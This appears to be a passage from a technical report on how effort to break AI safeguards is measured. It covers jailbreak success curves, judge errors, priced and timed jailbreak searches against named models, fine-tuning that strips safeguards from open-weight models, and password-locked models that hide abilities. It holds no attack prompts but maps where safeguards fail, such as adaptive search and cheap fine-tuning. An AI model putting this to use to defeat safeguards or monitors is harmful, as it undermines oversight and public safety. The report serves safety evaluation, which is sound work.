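Restricted mean jailbreak discovery summarises the curve by adding up its values after one strategy, two strategies and so on up to ten. The total runs from 0 to 10 and is higher when jailbreaks come early. But curves that a developer would regard as very different can have the same total. The total is 5 if the first strategy breaks half of the prompts and later ones break no more, and it is also 5 if nothing works until the sixth strategy, which breaks every prompt.

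A hazard ratio compares two conditions by the chance that the next strategy works after all earlier ones have failed. Talokar and colleagues used hazard ratios to compare six languages with English, allowing each harmful task its own level of difficulty. For Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, so attacks in Telugu were less likely to succeed at each step than attacks in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08, so attacks in Urdu were more likely to succeed. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between English and the other languages. With 18 comparisons, about one interval would exclude 1 by chance, so the results for Hindi on Qwen3-Next (0.62 to 0.98) and French on Gemini 3 Flash (1.04 to 1.64), which only narrowly exclude 1, are weak evidence.

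A hazard ratio of 2 doubles the chance that each strategy works, but it less than doubles the share of attacks that eventually succeed. If each strategy has a 10% chance of working, ten strategies succeed 65% of the time. Doubling the chance to 20% raises this to 89%. The method also assumes that the ratio stays the same from the first strategy to the last, which may be wrong if a language helps at first but not against the hardest tasks.

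### How errors by automated judges add up

Testers rarely read thousands of replies themselves, so they use a language model as a judge. Even a small false-alarm rate can distort the results at large budgets. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of its replies as harmful. If these errors are independent, the reported success rate after N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

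| False alarms per reply | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

In the Beta example, where 1,000 attempts break 37% of requests, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise the measured rate to 77%. To keep the measured rate for a perfectly safe model below 1% at 1,000 attempts, the judge can make no more than about one false alarm per 100,000 replies. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 harmless replies with no false alarms. Having people check the replies that the judge flags is far easier.

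*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared human labels with a judge's labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. The judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. Judges may do better on ordinary output, which includes plain refusals that are easy to classify. This sample left those out because it contained only replies that one judge had already flagged.

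In one comparison, the judge's false alarms changed which attack looked best. An attack that samples many replies had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful. Independence is doubtful, because a request that misleads the judge once may do so again.

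*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling remained much more effective than a single attempt after correcting for replies wrongly judged harmful. In many settings, the correction affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most successful runs contained several harmful replies. Judging errors therefore do not fully explain why success rises with budget, although they may affect the measured size of the rise.

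Judges can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate for a single attempt as

t·a + f·(1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful replies the judge catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. In their example, the true rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more harmful replies from the second. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for every model and attack.

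Talokar and colleagues asked people to review 260 verdicts by the judge that decides whether each step of a harmful task is complete. People agreed with 99% of the judge's "complete" verdicts, and the judge caught 94% of the steps they considered complete. Whether one step is complete is probably easier to judge than whether a whole reply is harmful. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* still overstate how much useful help an attacker gets, because they counted compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not work.

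### Adaptive attackers, bans and patches

The Beta curve describes an attacker who keeps drawing attempts from the same source. Kazdan and colleagues say that their assumptions exclude jailbreak methods that learn from earlier replies. An attacker can also switch methods when one isn't working. If the original method has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt on some request, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is only about 10%. If the attacker switches after 100 failures to a method with a 1% chance per attempt, at least one of the remaining 900 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

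Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which attacks adapted to each defence beat 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The original tests of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Extrapolating from those tests would not have predicted this, because the new study used different attacks.

The curves also don't account for a commercial provider closing the attacker's account, which may happen long before 10,000 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

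Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban. If 1% of an attacker's attempts work, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding before being banned and needs two accounts on average. If one attempt in 10,000 works, the attacker needs about 100 accounts. Bans therefore add little effort for easy requests and a lot for hard ones, unless accounts are easy to replace.

Survival analysis can include accounts that the provider bans partway through a test, but the standard method assumes that a ban is unrelated to how near the attacker was to success. This assumption is probably false, because providers try to ban the most dangerous users first. Ignoring the problem could make a safeguard look stronger than it is if the banned accounts were those nearest to a jailbreak, or weaker if they were the least skilled.

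Patches change the attacker's chances of success. If a developer fixes a weakness after 500 attempts, the first half of a 1,000-attempt curve describes the old version of the system. An update can also make the safeguards easier to break for some requests, so the old curve isn't necessarily an upper limit on the attacker's success. The tester has to measure the new version separately, preferably with attacks that take the fix into account.

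## What it costs to break safeguards, in money and in working hours

Each attempt to jailbreak a commercial model costs money. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. AISI and several companies instead report how long their testers worked. The two approaches give very different impressions of how hard it is to break the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

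### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The attacker in FAR.AI's study combines known techniques at random and looks for a combination that is universal in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The simplest price is the total spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues consider this incomplete, because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and because many of the finds may be variants of the same idea. They therefore also estimate the cost of finding one jailbreak in one domain by multiplying four quantities:

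price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per attempt depends on the number of tokens and the provider's rates. To save money, the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. A candidate that survives goes on to a total of 103 requests and must succeed on at least 75% of them, which means 78. If a share s of candidates survives the screen, the average number of attempts per candidate is

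8 + 95·s.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates survive the screen, and one candidate in 50 passes the full test. The attacker averages 12.75 attempts per candidate and 50 candidates per search, which costs about $64. Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 attempts and the search would cost $515.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size formula. It is meant to give an attacker an 80% chance of accepting a candidate that works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. But the pass mark of 78 successes is too low to meet the 5% limit. A candidate that works exactly 75% of the time would pass almost half the time, or a little over a third of the time after a discount that the model applies to borderline candidates. Meeting the limit would take a pass mark of about 85.

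Many attackers wouldn't test whether a jailbreak is universal, because someone with three questions can just try it on those three. The cost of this test strongly affects the estimated price of a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues report that their price falls as the definition of "universal" becomes stricter, partly because a stricter cut-off needs a smaller sample, although finding a jailbreak that meets a stricter definition should normally cost more.

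The correction for near-duplicates raises the estimated effort when the working candidates share techniques. For ten equally good jailbreaks, the correction factor is 1 if they have nothing in common and 5.5 if every pair has an overlap of one half. Timm and colleagues reason that similar jailbreaks form one slightly larger target, which is harder to find than many scattered ones. In a random search, however, similarity makes no difference. If ten candidates in 1,000 work, each draw has a 1% chance of success whether or not the ten resemble one another. If all 1,000 work and every pair has an overlap of one half, the first draw succeeds, but the formula gives an estimate of about 500 draws. Similarity may still matter to the developer, since one fix could stop all the variants.

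### What FAR.AI found

The search difficulties in this table are new calculations from the published counts, using the formula log₂(1/p).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Spending per jailbreak found | Modelled price of one jailbreak in one domain | Search difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | $102 to $206, except biology | 4.0 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | $307 to $581, except biology | 5.8 bits |
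| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | At least 8.4 bits |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | At least 8.4 bits |

Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 3.6 to 4.3 bits for Grok and 5.1 to 6.5 for Gemini. The difficulty is much lower for an expert. Of 500 combinations that one experienced tester chose, 385 were universal against Grok in at least one domain, which is a difficulty of 0.4 bits. The same calculation for Gemini gives 1.1 bits. Expertise therefore lowered the difficulty by about 3.6 bits for Grok and 4.7 for Gemini, although the tester didn't tailor the combinations to either model. Random and expert-chosen attacks were strongest against almost the same models and domains (rank correlation 0.93), so the tester was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

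The two ways of calculating a price can give different answers about which domain is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok in its weakest domain, cyber. The four-part formula puts cyber at $206, making it Grok's most expensive domain to break apart from biology. On average, $58 bought a jailbreak for at least one domain. The announcement describes that sum as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the random finds worked in a single domain.

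Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests to the models ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

The security company Gray Swan publishes test results for newer models than those in the table in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In these tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which is 6.2 and 4.1 bits on a logarithmic scale. These can't be compared with the bits in the table, because succeeding on one attempt is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain.

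### The rule of three

When a search finds nothing, testers can still put an upper limit on how common successes are. If 0.3% of candidates worked, 1,000 random draws would all fail only about 5% of the time. If working candidates were any more common, the search would probably have found one. In general, n failures and no successes give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. (The exact number is 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20.)

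At the limit of 0.3%, an attacker who draws at random needs about 334 candidates on average. The figures of at least 8.4 bits and $14,200, or about $43 per candidate, are both based on this number.

Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This doesn't follow, because the 95% applies to the share of candidates that work, while $14,200 is the average cost when that share is exactly 0.3%. At that share, a random searcher has a 63% chance of succeeding within 334 candidates, and so of spending no more than $14,200, and a 5% chance of succeeding within the first 17, for about $720.

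The limit also applies only to random draws from FAR.AI's own pool. The 67 techniques can form over 100 million valid combinations, and the search sampled them roughly evenly across 23 main strategies.

### Why the $14,200 is the same for every model

The cost of 334 candidates should differ between models because providers charge different prices. Timm and colleagues don't explain why it doesn't, but their other results strongly hint at the reason. The same $14,200 appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, and also with and without the screening step. The cost stays between $13,900 and $14,200 as the number of screening attempts varies from zero to 30.

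The published price can't be right for a model that resists nearly everything. If almost all candidates fail the screen, an attacker makes about eight attempts on each instead of 103, so the price should fall to about a thirteenth. The published figure matches what we would expect if nearly every candidate went through all 103 attempts at a common price of about 41 cents.

Grok's own results suggest a much lower limit. The random search cost $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks, or about $3,650 in total. It included at least 40,000 attempts, so an attempt cost nine cents or less on average. If attempts in biology cost the same, testing 334 candidates on eight requests each would cost about $240, and testing them on all 103 would cost about $3,100.

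The $14,200 is therefore not comparable with the lower prices in the table, which include the savings from screening. Without screening, and again leaving out biology, Timm and colleagues report prices of $719 to $954 per domain for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The $14,200 is 15 to 20 times the Grok price and two to seven times the Gemini price, rather than over a hundred times. Universal jailbreaks were at least 21 times as common for Grok as for the two resistant models, and at least six times as common for Gemini. The true gaps may be much larger than a search of 1,000 candidates can show.

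### What the price leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because of the expense of running an adaptive search for every candidate and request, but a real attacker needs to run only one search. They describe these attacks as particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The price could therefore be most misleading for the models that look strongest.

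The price also leaves out software and replacement accounts, so it is too low for someone starting from nothing. It can be too high for a skilled attacker because it excludes adaptive attacks.

The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of true breaks, judging by human labels on 600 attempts. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the 75% cut-off. In biology, where the grader missed a third of true breaks, that jailbreak would score about 67% and usually fall below the cut-off.

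No jailbreak counted as universal against Grok 4.5 or Gemini in biology, probably because the protection there is real. The same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, and both providers' systems rejected over 80% of plain biology requests before they reached the model. The counts in other domains are probably too low, though.

### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long an expert takes to develop a strong universal jailbreak, one that elicits forbidden information roughly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. In its best-known comparison, which concerns biological misuse, this took ten minutes for one system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

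The 40-fold ratio comes from a single time for each system, so it is weak evidence for a precise ratio and is not a measured rate of progress. If the chance of success is the same in every minute of a search, times vary a great deal by luck. A new calculation on that assumption gives a 95% range of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the true ratio of average times. The difference is more believable than this range suggests, because the shorter attack used a publicly known weakness and the longer one required a new method.

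The comparison also isn't typical of the industry. AISI found large differences between recent systems from different providers, and the same model could take much less time to break in domains other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Davies describes attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. If the testers who needed seven hours had better methods than those who needed ten minutes, the increase in time understates how much the safeguards improved.

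OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including in long exchanges where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. Six hours is therefore an upper bound on the effort needed to break the version tested, but not necessarily the released one.

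### Bounties and hours without a break

Total effort is much larger in bounty programmes. In the one described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of Anthropic's filters. None found a universal jailbreak that met the programme's standard, which required answers to ten forbidden questions.

The rule of three also applies to hours, if successes arrive at a constant rate. No success in 3,000 hours gives 95% confidence that this group would find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. But the participants averaged only about 16 hours each, and many probably began with the same ideas, so the result is weak evidence of what one skilled person could do by working on the problem for 200 hours and learning throughout.

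Anthropic's next test shows how much the results depend on the version of the filters. The early filters blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so the company built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for about a week in February 2025. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. That is 925 hours of effort by all participants for each success, but each winner could have spent at most about a week.

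In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that over 1,700 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a successor that uses less compute. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. That limit is looser than the one for the 2025 prototype only because the testers worked fewer hours, so it doesn't show that the newer filters are weaker.

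### 700,000 hours of machine time

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years. At an assumed price of one dollar per hour, the search would cost over $700,000.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take a model hundreds of steps.

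| Conditions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards at the time | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's ability, and the safeguards stopped most of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the final 0% is for an attack OpenAI already knew about when it made the fixes, so a new attack could do better.

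The 700,000 hours cover several search methods, not just the time needed to find one jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the search had used when its best attack appeared. If that happened after 1% of the search, an attacker with the same software might need 7,000 hours. A curve of the best attack's success against computing time would be much more informative than the total.

### GPT-5.6 under two measures

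GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations. But AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and OpenAI acknowledges that the testers often needed only hours. These jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of ability.

| | FAR.AI's test | AISI's tests |
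|---|---|---|
| Version | Public model, in the week after OpenAI published its system card | Versions that OpenAI changed between rounds |
| Attack | Fixed combinations, run automatically | Experts who could revise an attack as they learned |
| Access | The model's replies | Also the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and immediate verdicts from the filters |
| Tasks | Single requests, some with scripted follow-ups | Included long tasks for agents |
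| Result in cyber | No universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

Both results can be true because AISI's is an upper bound on the effort an expert with inside access needs, while FAR.AI's is a lower bound for a random search with fixed attacks. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,200, far below $14,200.

FAR.AI's experienced tester also failed against GPT-5.6 with 500 hand-picked combinations of techniques, so skill in choosing techniques doesn't explain the difference on its own. But that tester couldn't revise the combinations in response to the model's replies. Inside access makes revision much more effective, because a user who sees a refusal doesn't know whether the model, a filter or the monitor caused it. AISI's testers could see which filter had reacted and read the monitor's reasons. In the terms of the leakage experiments, each of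 their queries leaked much more information.

FAR.AI also tested a later version of the model, after OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. Some of the attacks that worked in June may have failed in July. But AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, so the fixes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, about two months after its release, although AISI had broken an earlier version of its cyber safeguards in six hours. Neither case shows how much of the difference comes from access, adaptation or later fixes. To separate these causes, two equally skilled groups of AISI testers could attack the released model, one with an ordinary account and one with inside access. Using separate groups would prevent either from reusing what the other had learned.

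OpenAI also argues that cyber jailbreaks may be harder to use than they look. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the attacker's effort increases exponentially. This depends on whether a failure forces the attacker to start again. If each of 50 exchanges has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and any failure means starting again, about one in 194 runs succeeds. If the attacker can repeat just the failed exchange, the whole task takes about 56 exchanges on average, and the effort grows only in proportion to the task's length. Account bans make restarts more likely. A universal jailbreak largely removes the problem for the attacker, so AISI's findings on long tasks matter more than a single harmful answer would.

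### What an expert hour means when software does the searching

An expert hour used to mean roughly an hour of one person writing prompts and reading replies, but it can now include a very large number of automated attempts. FAR.AI's tester specified 500 combinations and left software to run and grade them. The private companies that tested GPT-5.6 for over a month also combined human and automated methods. OpenAI has trained an attack model called GPT-Red that invents new strategies by practising against other models. It is currently best at prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material such as a web page take control of an agent.

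If one attempt in 1,000 works, a tester who sends 20 attempts an hour by hand has a 13% chance of success after seven hours. A second tester, who spends one hour setting up a program that makes 10,000 attempts overnight, is practically certain to succeed. Measured in expert hours, the second attack takes a seventh of the effort against the same safeguard.

A fall in expert hours from one year to the next may reflect better attack software rather than weaker safeguards. To tell these apart, testers would have to report the hours of human attention, the time from start to finish, the number of attempts and the computing used. They could also run the new software against an older system whose difficulty they had already measured. If the older system now takes one hour to break instead of seven, a new system that takes seven hours with the same software has stronger safeguards.

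Automation could also weaken the assumption that novices need much longer than experts. That assumption is reasonable when breaking a safeguard depends on the tester's own skill. If much of the skill is built into a program that anyone can run, a novice may take about as long as an expert, and the main obstacles become getting the program, paying for the attempts and avoiding bans.

### Older ways of rating effort

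Other fields have long rated security by the effort of an attack. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards, gives points for five things an attacker needs: time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to the product and equipment. More points mean a more demanding attack. The general version of the scheme includes these values:

| What the attack needs | Points |
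|---|---|
| Up to a day / a month / two months | 0 / 4 / 7 |
| A layman / a proficient person / an expert | 0 / 3 / 6 |
| Public / restricted / sensitive knowledge of the design | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| Standard / specialised / custom-made equipment | 0 / 4 / 7 |

An attack scores 13 points if it takes an expert less than a day with sensitive inside knowledge, standard equipment and unlimited access. AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 would score roughly the same. An attack that takes an expert two months with only public knowledge also scores 13. Both attacks fall in the enhanced-basic band, the second-lowest of five.

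The scheme counts AISI's inside knowledge as equivalent to up to two months of work, which "within hours" leaves out. But nobody has measured how much work such knowledge saves against AI safeguards. The points reflect expert judgement about conventional products, and a few hours of classifier feedback might save an attacker two days or six months. The smart-card version of the scheme also scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, which most jailbreak studies don't do.

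A similar rating for jailbreaks may be coming. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, which software companies use to score vulnerabilities. Ease of deployment is closer to the effort of reusing a jailbreak than of finding one, so such a grade would complement expert hours.

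Safes have a simpler rating. The American testing company UL rates a safe TL-15 or TL-30 if its door resists skilled testers with specified tools for 15 or 30 minutes. Only net working time counts, so the clock stops when the testers rest or change tools. They know the safe's design beforehand, and the safe fails if they open the door or cut a hole of a stated size.

The time taken to break an AI safeguard would mean more if it were reported with similar rules about tools, inside knowledge and what counts as success. Stopping the clock is harder to copy, because a tester may be planning the next attack while software runs the current one.

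The rating suits safes because burglars have little time before someone notices them. A jailbreaker can stop for a week and then continue, unless the provider has detected the attempts and closed the account. Burglars also have to repeat the work for every safe, while jailbreakers can share what they find.

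## Effort to remove safeguards from downloadable models

A provider can count and limit queries only when they pass through its own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, ask it anything as often as they like, and switch off any filter that came with it. A refused request uses only the computing for one answer, and the provider has no account to ban. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) therefore rules out access rules and controls on inputs and outputs as safeguards for such models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can't recall a model either. They give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month.

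Once a model has been downloaded, the only safeguards left are those in its parameters, which anyone with a copy can change. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. L, the least effort that defeats the safeguard, is therefore finite for every open-weight model, and a defence can raise it but not make it infinite. L also has a ceiling, because nobody would put more effort into removing a safeguard than into training a similar model from scratch.

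### Steps, tokens and dollars

Researchers mostly measure this effort in training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its parameters are adjusted once. The table expresses a single test in several units. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the test, which involved fine-tuning models with 6.9 billion parameters on biology texts. The figures for operations and the share of the original training are new calculations that assume six operations per parameter for each training token.

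| Unit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training steps | About 10,000 |
| Tokens | 305 million, from two passes through the same texts |
| Operations | About 13 million trillion |
| Machine time | About 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips |
| Share of the original training | About 0.06% |
| Dollars | About $200 |

The $200 figure is the cost of an unsuccessful attack, as the models still showed substantial resistance when the test ended. The figure comes from *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that treats it as the approximate cost of defeating the safeguard.

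Training steps are a poor unit for comparing studies because batches differ in size. An earlier test used 1,000 steps of 64 examples, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 10,000 steps of 16, which is about ten times as many steps but only about 2.5 times as many examples. All of these units also leave out the effort of collecting the texts and finding settings that work. If an attacker tries 40 settings and one succeeds, counting only the successful run understates the computing by a factor of up to 40.

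Dollar figures also go out of date. The essay estimates that better hardware alone makes computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year, and that better algorithms raise this to 4.2 times. At the faster rate, costs fall 74-fold in three years, so removing a safeguard would have to cost about $740,000 today to still cost $10,000 then. However, the faster rate is for training new models, and fine-tuning may not become cheaper as quickly.

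### Why early claims of durability failed

In 2024, two defences, RepNoise and TAR, seemed to withstand a lot of fine-tuning. The RepNoise paper reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper claimed that dangerous biology knowledge stayed suppressed for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original tests almost exactly but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range of these runs, but in some runs the defence failed completely. On the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Glukhov and colleagues also used, TAR's protected model began at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. For each of three attacks, the best of the five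 runs raised this to over 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. If one run in five works, a defence that seems unbreakable in a single test only makes the attacker use five times as much computing.

Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks run with standard training software broke both defences more reliably than attacks run with the developers' own software. An early version of TAR scored over 45% without any fine-tuning when the questions were formatted as ordinary chat messages. The TAR study also summarised its results as an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach, although an attacker would use the most effective one.

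Qi and colleagues also found that neither defence had removed the knowledge it was meant to remove. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and TAR's model recovered much of its score after training on texts that the defence wasn't meant to affect. Training can't teach a model facts that are absent from the training texts, so the models must still have had the knowledge. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to stated tools and conditions, as the ratings for safes do.

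### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by filtering their training data. They trained several models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of them, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which excluded about 8% of the main training documents. A second version of the filter used another language model to keep harmless documents in part of the data that would otherwise have been removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and didn't noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

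Always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that models could guess from the options alone. They found that, on the remaining questions, filtered models resisted fine-tuning for over ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid the added defences.

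The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right document doesn't need to fine-tune the model, but may also gain less from it. One of the added defences, circuit breaking, made models bad at using these documents, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to stronger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original questions, so filtering had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. They conclude that it works best for entire scientific fields and poorly for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

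### Results from 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters, including the Qwen3 family. For each model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general test score by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 64 examples brought two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, to 0.86 and 0.93.

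How well the defence Booster worked depended on the strength of the attack. Against at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful examples, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, scores were at least 0.82 on all three models tested. Booster stops working somewhere between these two attacks, but Hossain and colleagues didn't measure where, so their results don't show how much effort it adds for an attacker.

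They also excluded defences that rely on the model's ignorance, such as filtered training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. On the filtered subject, its largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios measure how much filtering reduced learning, not the effort needed to teach the model the subject afterwards. In a separate test on models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

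*DETER*, published in November 2026, is less favourable to filtering. It counts the tokens of medical text needed to make a protected model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one. In models with about one billion parameters, undoing unlearning took roughly 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing filtering. The studies used different models and filters, so both results may be correct, but they don't support a general ranking of the two methods.

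*DETER* proposes a method that suppresses a subject during the model's original training. Undoing this took about 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering, and the fine-tuning needed grew more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. Such growth would help defenders, since the most dangerous models are probably large. But the largest model tested, at a billion parameters, is still small, and developers often overestimate their own defences. Hossain and colleagues note that developers have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted only several hundred.

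Few companies publish such tests for their own models. Casper and colleagues identify gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. Fine-tuning may also not be the easiest attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, argues that people who run a model themselves can often get what they want with much less effort and without changing its parameters.

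### Description length

Counting examples doesn't show how much an attacker has to teach the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, describes models trained to hide their mathematical ability unless the prompt contains a password. Eight worked solutions restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice tasks took more examples, because each answer is only about one token long. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits, while a worked solution can carry hundreds.

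*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to send. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. The description length is the total length of Alice's messages.

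Some of those bits would be needed even with the fully trained model, because it still isn't certain of the answers. Donoway and colleagues subtract them:

excess description length = total bits sent − n × (average bits per new answer after training)

where n is the number of examples. The result estimates how much the model learned that also helps with new questions from the same source.

For a set of 1,000 yes/no questions, a model might at first give each answer a probability of 50%, so each correct answer takes 1 bit to encode. After training, it gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, which takes 0.0145 bits. This change could occur in three cases. In the first, the model already stores all the answers but doesn't output them, and one example is enough to change that. In the second, it has to learn 1,000 unrelated facts, and the test covers the same facts. In the third, the answers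 are coin flips, and the test uses new flips.

| Case | Bits sent | Bits still needed after training | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | 15.5 | 14.5 | 1 |
| Absent facts | 1,000 | 14.5 | 985.5 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The first two models look identical before training and equally good afterwards, but one needed about 1 bit and the other nearly 1,000 bits. In the third case, the model may have memorised every answer, but that doesn't help it on the test.

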